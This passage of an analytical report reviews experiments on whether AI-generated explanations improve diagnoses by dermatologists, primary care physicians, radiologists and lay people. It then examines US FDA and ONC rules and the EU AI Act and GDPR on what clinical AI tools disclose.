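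Xu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4V, to write the explanations. They gave it the image and the label chosen by a separate classifier, and asked it to explain that label. The text therefore could not report the classifier's reasoning. It is a second model's justification, like the sentence about blood pressure on the kidney screen. In one case the classifier labeled a harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match in shape. According to the researchers, the explanations rarely cited features that were absent but often relied on ones that were ambiguous or only partly present.

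Three dermatologists rated each explanation for how accurately it described the image and how much it supported a diagnosis. These ratings measure plausibility, and lay people did not distinguish good explanations from bad even by that standard. When the AI was right, written text had the most noticeable advantage over heat maps and similar images when the explanations were low-quality.

### The same displays for physicians

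The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, most of which showed one of four diseases: eczema, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a skin lymphoma. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Showing them the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and adding a written explanation to the prediction raised it by 17.7 points over the same baseline.

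DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same two figures from the published article and the same results for lay people who saw written explanations. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. On average they did, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better, so the experiment can't show which display is better for physicians.

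The gains would also be smaller in practice. The researchers chose images so that the AI would be correct about 79% of the time, but its balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was 48% in testing.

Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy under any display. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a firewall against bad advice, but the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5% and could not fall much further. Physicians who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis also kept the same score, so counting how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been a better test of resistance. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, where clinicians started at 73%, biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11 points.

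The physicians were at least cautious. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. They seem to have often listed the AI's suggestion second or third. This caution limits the harm from wrong advice but also the benefit of correct advice.

Written explanations did not improve physicians' accuracy, but they may have helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the improvement held when the AI was wrong. This result is promising, but it may not show that each physician knew which diagnoses to doubt. The reported p-value for the 0.49 fits a comparison of about 26 physicians, each counted once. If the researchers calculated it that way, the correlation shows only that the more accurate physicians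 were more confident.

### Whether to show the advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In half of the combinations, participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In the other half, they saw the AI's advice from the start and then reconsidered the image with the advice hidden, so everyone decided twice.

Final accuracy was almost the same whether lay people and physicians saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. The argument for asking people first is based instead on the share of participants who were deferential, which the researchers defined as being right only on images where the AI was right. Showing the advice first increased this share by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group shown written explanations.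 Each of the eight combinations of display and order had about 19 physicians, so that increase amounts to about four people.

The measure also does not separate deference from lack of knowledge. Each physician saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two such images wrong in 78% of cases, and could then count as deferential. The finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice also follows partly from the definition, because people who know more are more likely to be right when the AI is wrong.

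Other evidence favours early advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The two findings are compatible because a doctor with no hypothesis is easier to influence, which helps if the suggestion is right and harms if it is wrong. Asking doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's suggestion is therefore most useful where the AI makes many errors that the doctor could catch alone.

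### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from an experiment Spitzer and colleagues ran in late 2025. In it, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience each diagnosed 20 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

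The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group had no AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, which the researchers prompted to give one group a single answer with little or no explanation, another a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, and the third step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| GPT-4's output | Gain over no AI (points) | 95% interval | GPT-4's own accuracy |
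| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 | 75% |
| Five diagnoses | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 65% (first), 80% (any of five) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 | 80% |

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

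The last column shows a problem with this conclusion. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it gave a single answer. The 7.2-point advantage equals about one and a half extra correct cases per radiologist, and GPT-4's one extra correct answer could account for up to one of them.

The researchers tried to separate these effects in two ways. One was a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. In that model, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the single answer, which suggests that the format itself had an effect. But GPT-4 was right about different cases in different groups, and some of those cases may have been easier than others.

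A further analysis included only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three AI groups or incorrect in all three. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the single answer, 95.8% with five diagnoses and 94.0% with the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect, and the list of five did slightly better than the reasoning. This is weak evidence against the reasoning too, because the percentages correspond to only eight of the 20 cases (149 correct answers out of 24 × 8 in the group without AI, for example) and are so high that there was little room for one format to beat another.

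The data on wrong answers fit the researchers' conclusion less well. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning still gave the same diagnosis 30% of the time. With the single answer, the figure was 25% or 31%, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Seeing the reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors than seeing none. It had a clear advantage only over the list of five, where radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list discourages people from thinking of diagnoses that are not on it.

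The researchers could have gotten a clearer answer with a small design change: generating one step-by-step response per case, then showing one group the full response and another only its final diagnosis. Both groups would then have seen the same correct and incorrect diagnoses. The reasoning would also have come from the model that made the diagnosis, unlike GPT-4V's text in the dermatology study. The researchers would still have needed a separate test, such as planting a hint, to check whether the reasoning was faithful.

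### Why the results differ

The table gives the difference in accuracy between people who saw an answer with an explanation and people who saw the answer alone. For the two experiments by Xu and colleagues, it uses the written explanations.

| Study | Participants | Source of the explanation | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 dermatology clinicians | Characteristics that the software detected | +0.9 |
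| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 dermatologists | A separate output of the same network | +2.8 (significant) |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | A second model | +2.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | A second model | −8.1 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | The model that made the diagnosis | +7.2 (significant) |

The five results conflict less than they appear to, since a rough calculation suggests that a true benefit of about 2 points would be compatible with all of them. The largest differences, in both directions, come from the experiments with only 20 to 40 doctors per display, where chance has the most influence. Both significant gains have an obvious alternative cause, repeated viewing in one study and more accurate answers in the other.

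The participants' knowledge may also matter. A radiologist can check each step of an argument about a CT scan against the scan. A primary care physician who rarely sees skin lymphoma has less knowledge to check a fluent written explanation against, and may reasonably give it little weight.

In all these studies, the AI was also more accurate on average than the people using it, so anything that made them accept more of its answers would raise their scores, whether or not they understood the reasons. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists, and the melanoma software was more accurate than the average dermatologist who used it in 2024. Better overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation improved anyone's judgement.

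The discouraging results from cases where the AI was wrong help distinguish between the two possibilities. Compared with an answer alone, explanations made dermatologists slightly more likely to accept wrong advice in 2024, increased lay people's losses and made no clear difference to radiologists. The primary care physicians were wrong too often on their own for their results to show much either way.

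### Expertise and differences between clinicians

The studies disagree about who benefits from explanations. In the 2024 study, dermatologists with more experience of examining magnified images gained slightly more from explanations, while those who rarely examined them tended to lose accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.2. The 2025 study showed no correlation, possibly because the researchers asked about years in dermatology instead of how often participants examined magnified images.

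By contrast, in an experiment with 223 physicians that Rosenbacke describes, marks on chest X-rays improved the diagnoses of emergency and internal medicine physicians but not those of radiologists, who presumably needed less help finding the abnormality. The study's title refers to correct advice, so non-specialists may not benefit from marks in the wrong place.

Xu and colleagues provide the best comparison of how expertise affects reliance on AI, because they gave the same task to physicians and 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This fits the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which expertise reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

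Averages also hide differences between people with similar training. When Chanda and colleagues added explanations in 2024, 52 participants became more accurate, 34 became less accurate and 30 stayed the same. In the 2025 study, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Explanations may have harmed some of these clinicians, but each person diagnosed only 14 or 16 lesions, so one changed diagnosis moves a person's score by six or seven percentage points. Researchers would need many more cases per person to identify those whom explanations harm.

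## What US and EU rules require a tool to show

Reasons on a screen can change how the law treats a tool, whether or not they improve a doctor's decisions. In the United States they help determine whether software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require a company to show that one is safe and effective before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets all four of these conditions:

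1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

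The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may satisfy the law in other ways.

The first condition rules out software that analyses X-rays, scans or photographs of skin, even if it displays reasons for its output. The chest X-ray classifiers and the melanoma software would therefore be devices with or without a heat map. A tool that works from a radiologist's written report can still qualify. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream fails the first condition.

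A tool can be regulated as a device without anyone having tested whether its display helps doctors. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,450 AI devices by the end of 2025, and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of cleared devices.

### The 2022 and 2026 guidance

The FDA issued the current guidance in January 2026 to replace a version from September 2022. Its advice on what to disclose for the independent-review condition has changed little. The FDA recommends that developers provide:

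- the tool's intended use, users and patients
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the patients in the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

The FDA expects adequate background information even if the software is complex or proprietary. In the 2026 version of its guidance, it adds that developers should put the information that matters most for the decision first and offer more detail on request, to avoid overloading the reader. The clinicians and AI experts Mingels and colleagues interviewed asked for the same arrangement.

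The FDA says automation bias can lead professionals to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. In 2022 it discussed this bias and time pressure mainly under the third condition, on recommendations. It now discusses both under the condition on independent review, reasoning that a professional who must act immediately has no time to review anything. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails that condition however much it discloses. One of the FDA's examples is an alert that detects sepsis from patient information, which fits the Epic Sepsis Model.

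Urgency probably makes automation bias worse, but having time does not prevent it. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians read written cases without an emergency to attend to, and explanations still did not offset the harm from biased models.

The largest change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, a risk score for a specific disease or a single recommended treatment counted as a specific output and failed the third condition. Developers who wanted the exemption had to offer a list of options. The FDA still says a specific diagnostic or treatment directive fails. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA pairs its examples of software covered by this policy with close variants it will still regulate.

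| Tolerated | Still regulated as a device |
| --- | --- |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| One care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during the operation or hospital stay, from near real-time measurements |
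| One diagnosis drafted from a radiologist's written findings | The same diagnosis when the software also analyses the image |

In each pair, the difference is urgency or the type of input, not how easy the model is to understand.

The FDA previously preferred tools to show a list of options because it assumed that a list leaves clinicians more room for judgement. But in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice more often when it came in a list of five, so tolerating single answers does not necessarily increase automation bias.

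### Reasoning or supporting evidence

The "basis" for a recommendation could mean the model's reasoning or the evidence that supports its advice. In most of the FDA's examples, it means the evidence. The basis is the practice guidelines being implemented for software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, and a set of clinical studies for software that ranks chemotherapy drugs.

The FDA comes closer to asking for reasoning in some of its guidance. It says a professional will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. It also describes a tool that fails partly because users can't find out which key variables influenced its recommendations.

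For guideline software, the two meanings refer to the same thing. If a guideline recommends a drug for patients with a certain test result, the software checks the result and shows the match, which is both its reasoning and the evidence for its advice. The meanings refer to different things when a model has learned from past records. A validation study might show that the kidney screen's predictions are usually accurate, which would be good evidence for trusting the 32% but would not explain why this woman's score was 32% and not 12%.

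In practice, "basis" mostly means supporting evidence and enough information about the patient for a doctor to form an independent judgement. The FDA lists machine learning among the acceptable methods and does not require developers to test whether an explanation is faithful. This is a reasonable reading of a law about whether doctors can think for themselves, but a doctor could still independently review the false rationale about blood pressure, find it medically sound and accept the score for that reason.

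The condition also depends on what the developer intends. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design works, but the law does not require proof that doctors actually review anything.

### Applying the condition to three tools

Suppose a points score uses age, blood pressure during surgery and diabetes to predict the risk of complications over the following year. If the developer publishes the points, a description of the patients used to derive them and the validation results, a doctor can check every input and redo the calculation. The score should meet the independent-review condition, and the lung transplant example suggests that the FDA would tolerate its single figure. If the same score triggered an alarm for a complication expected within hours, it would be a device, even though it would be just as easy to understand. The 48 hours on the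 kidney screen fall between the time frames in the FDA's examples.

A black-box risk score with a list of factors could also qualify. In the FDA's example of software that does not qualify, the tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the written report and other records. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and it is not used for urgent decisions. It fails because users can't tell what information it uses, judge whether the results apply to their own patients, or see the key variables.

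A SHAP list is an obvious way to supply the key variables, but the FDA does not say how to check such a list or which comparison group to use. Two developers could therefore show different factors for the same patient and both appear to follow the advice. The recommendation to identify inputs may be more useful, because it could reveal that the kidney model receives a ward code even if the factor list omits it.

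None of the FDA's examples involves a language model. The closest is the chemotherapy software, which meets the condition because it explains how its developers selected the studies, provides the full reports, summarises the strength of each one and identifies those that best match the patient. It also shows the warnings on the drug's label. A similar tool for depression does not meet the condition because it omits the full reports, the best matches and the warnings.

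By this standard, an answer tool would have to do more than link to its sources. In the example of the 84-year-old woman with kidney disease, it would have to make clear that the trial it cites is a poor match for her. It would also have to explain how it chose its papers, not just list them. Because doctors can ask a general tool anything, its maker would have to consider questions outside the exemption, such as how to treat a patient who is collapsing or what a photograph of a rash shows.

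### The 31 source attributes

Another US rule applied to the records software that many of these tools run in. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

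ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required certified software to show users 31 "source attributes" of its predictive tools from January 2025. People often compare these attributes to a nutrition label or call them a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered, including who built and funded the tool, whom it was for, its known risks, its training data, its performance and the plan for monitoring it. Developers of certified software also had to manage the risks of these tools. The rule covered any predictive tool they supplied as part of their certified product, even if another company had built it.

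For the kidney tool, some of the entries might have looked like this:

| Attribute | Hypothetical entry |
| --- | --- |
| Funding | The company that sells the records software |
| Intended patients | Adults in the first two days after major surgery |
| Training data | 40,000 operations at two city hospitals |
| Performance on outside data | Not available |
| Monitoring | The developer checks accuracy once a year |

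The fourth entry would have been legal, because the regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), let developers state that information was not available on external validation, performance in the hospital's own data, or studies of the tool's effect on outcomes. A hospital would still learn that the information was missing, but the rule did not require anyone to do the missing test.

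All of this is transparency about the tool, and a doctor couldn't learn from the table why one patient scored 32%. ONC also used the term interpretability for information about the tool in general. In 2023, it described explainability or interpretability as developers' ability to explain in plain language how their models are meant to be used, according to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026) opposing the removal of the attributes.

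### Whether anyone read them

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the attributes. It argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them, and that no public evidence showed that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one.

The California Department of Justice disputed this, but its evidence mostly shows that people want transparency. It cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The coalition also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. People who join such an association probably care about transparency more than most, and rating information as important doesn't show that they read it.

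ONC's argument is weak too. The attributes had been compulsory for less than a year, and health records companies, which could have counted how often users opened them, did not have to publish the figures. The regulation required access only for "a limited set of identified users", so it would be unsurprising if doctors on the wards rarely saw them. Nonalgorithmic argues that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety, as did some public comments on the proposal. A committee might read the attributes once, before a purchase that affects thousands of patients, and a count of how often clinicians open them would miss that use. But nobody seems to have published evidence on how often committees read them either.

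ONC has now finalized the removal of the source attributes and the risk-management duty in its HTI-5 rule. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule cuts 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The original proposal would have cut 34. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, by which time the attributes will have been compulsory for just under two years.

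Nonalgorithmic says that for tools outside FDA review, the only federal protection left is a rule against discrimination. That slightly overstates the gap, because a developer who claims the exemption is still supposed to let doctors review the basis for the tool's recommendations, and the FDA's advice for doing so covers much of the same information as the attributes. But that advice is voluntary, whereas the attributes were required for certification.

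### The AI Act and the GDPR

The European Union regulates the tool through its AI Act and the decision through its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, notes that many clinical tools will fall into this category, especially those regulated as medical devices.

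| Provision | Who receives information | What they receive | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Hospitals and others that use a high-risk system | Instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, limits and risks, and help with interpreting its output | From 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People significantly affected by a decision based on a listed use | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably little effect before 2 December 2027 |
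| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to a decision based solely on automated processing | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Since 2018 |

The dates for Article 13 reflect amendments in 2026 that postponed the high-risk duties. Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so it will probably do little for patients until the duties for those uses begin.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the people using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It requires some details only "where applicable", including the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. A developer could plausibly comply by providing good instructions and a calibrated risk score, without giving reasons for each patient's score.

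Article 86 requires those who deploy a high-risk system to explain decisions to the people affected only if the system's use is listed in an annex to the Act. The list includes emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare, but not medical devices in general. Ankolekar describes the duty more broadly, as applying to anyone who deploys a high-risk system.

In Ankolekar's example, software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of malignancy and shows the radiologist a heat map, and the patient asks why the software rated it as likely cancer. This software is high-risk because it is a medical device, so Article 86 probably doesn't apply. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions probably don't either, because a radiologist makes the diagnosis. Ankolekar calls this a paradox because human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, can weaken their claim to an explanation.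 This is a particular problem if the radiologist simply deferred to the software.

The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this gap somewhat in cases about credit scoring. In 2023 it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on that score. A patient could try the same argument where doctors nearly always follow a score, but it is unclear whether a court would accept it.

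Ankolekar finds that neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice. The court partly answered this for the GDPR in 2025, when it ruled that giving people a complex formula is not enough, but that it could be enough to tell them how much different personal data would have changed the result. A developer could check such a statement by running the model again with different data, much like the test of changing the ward code on the kidney screen. But the ruling concerned a mobile phone contract, and the court did not consider what would help a patient choose a treatment.

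Ankolekar suggests that an explanation for patients should cover what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations and the alternatives. The measure of success would be whether patients could answer questions about these points afterwards, not whether the hospital had provided a document. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty using health information, so the two measures could give very different results. Little of the proposed explanation concerns the model's internal reasoning, and a patient could understand all of it without knowing which pixels the software had used.

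### Lighter and stricter rules

In the United States, the case for lighter rules comes mainly from the government and the software industry. ONC argues that the attributes discouraged investment, that clinicians didn't use them, and that other healthcare technology companies didn't face the same requirement. Its head, Thomas Keane, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the expected savings from the whole rule at $108.1 million a year, a figure that doesn't show what the attributes cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents electronic health records companies, welcomed the final rule in general terms without mentioning the attributes.

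The complaint about unequal treatment is fair. A company that sold a sepsis model separately from certified records software could avoid a duty that applied to a rival model built into that software. But extending the duty to models sold separately would also have solved the problem.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the attributes. The California Department of Justice argues that if providers find the labels hard to use, ONC should improve them. One of its examples is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care, which predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because Black patients tend to have less access to care, and so lower costs, the algorithm underestimated how sick they were. A label stating that the tool predicted costs would have given a hospital a reason to ask questions,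 even if a perfectly faithful list of factors for one patient did not expose the mistake.

Supporters of labels less often acknowledge that developers fill them in, and that a confident entry may be wrong. California mentions a healthcare AI company that settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products. Requiring independent tests would address this, but it would cost more than requiring disclosure.

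Nonalgorithmic also draws on records from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. The pilot deals with payment rather than diagnosis, but it shows that outcome records can reveal things a developer's description can't.

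Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts. A large hospital system may have the bargaining power to do that, but a small clinic probably won't. California began questioning hospitals about their algorithms in 2022, before HTI-1 existed. Many replied that they relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they generally knew little about how sellers had built their models.
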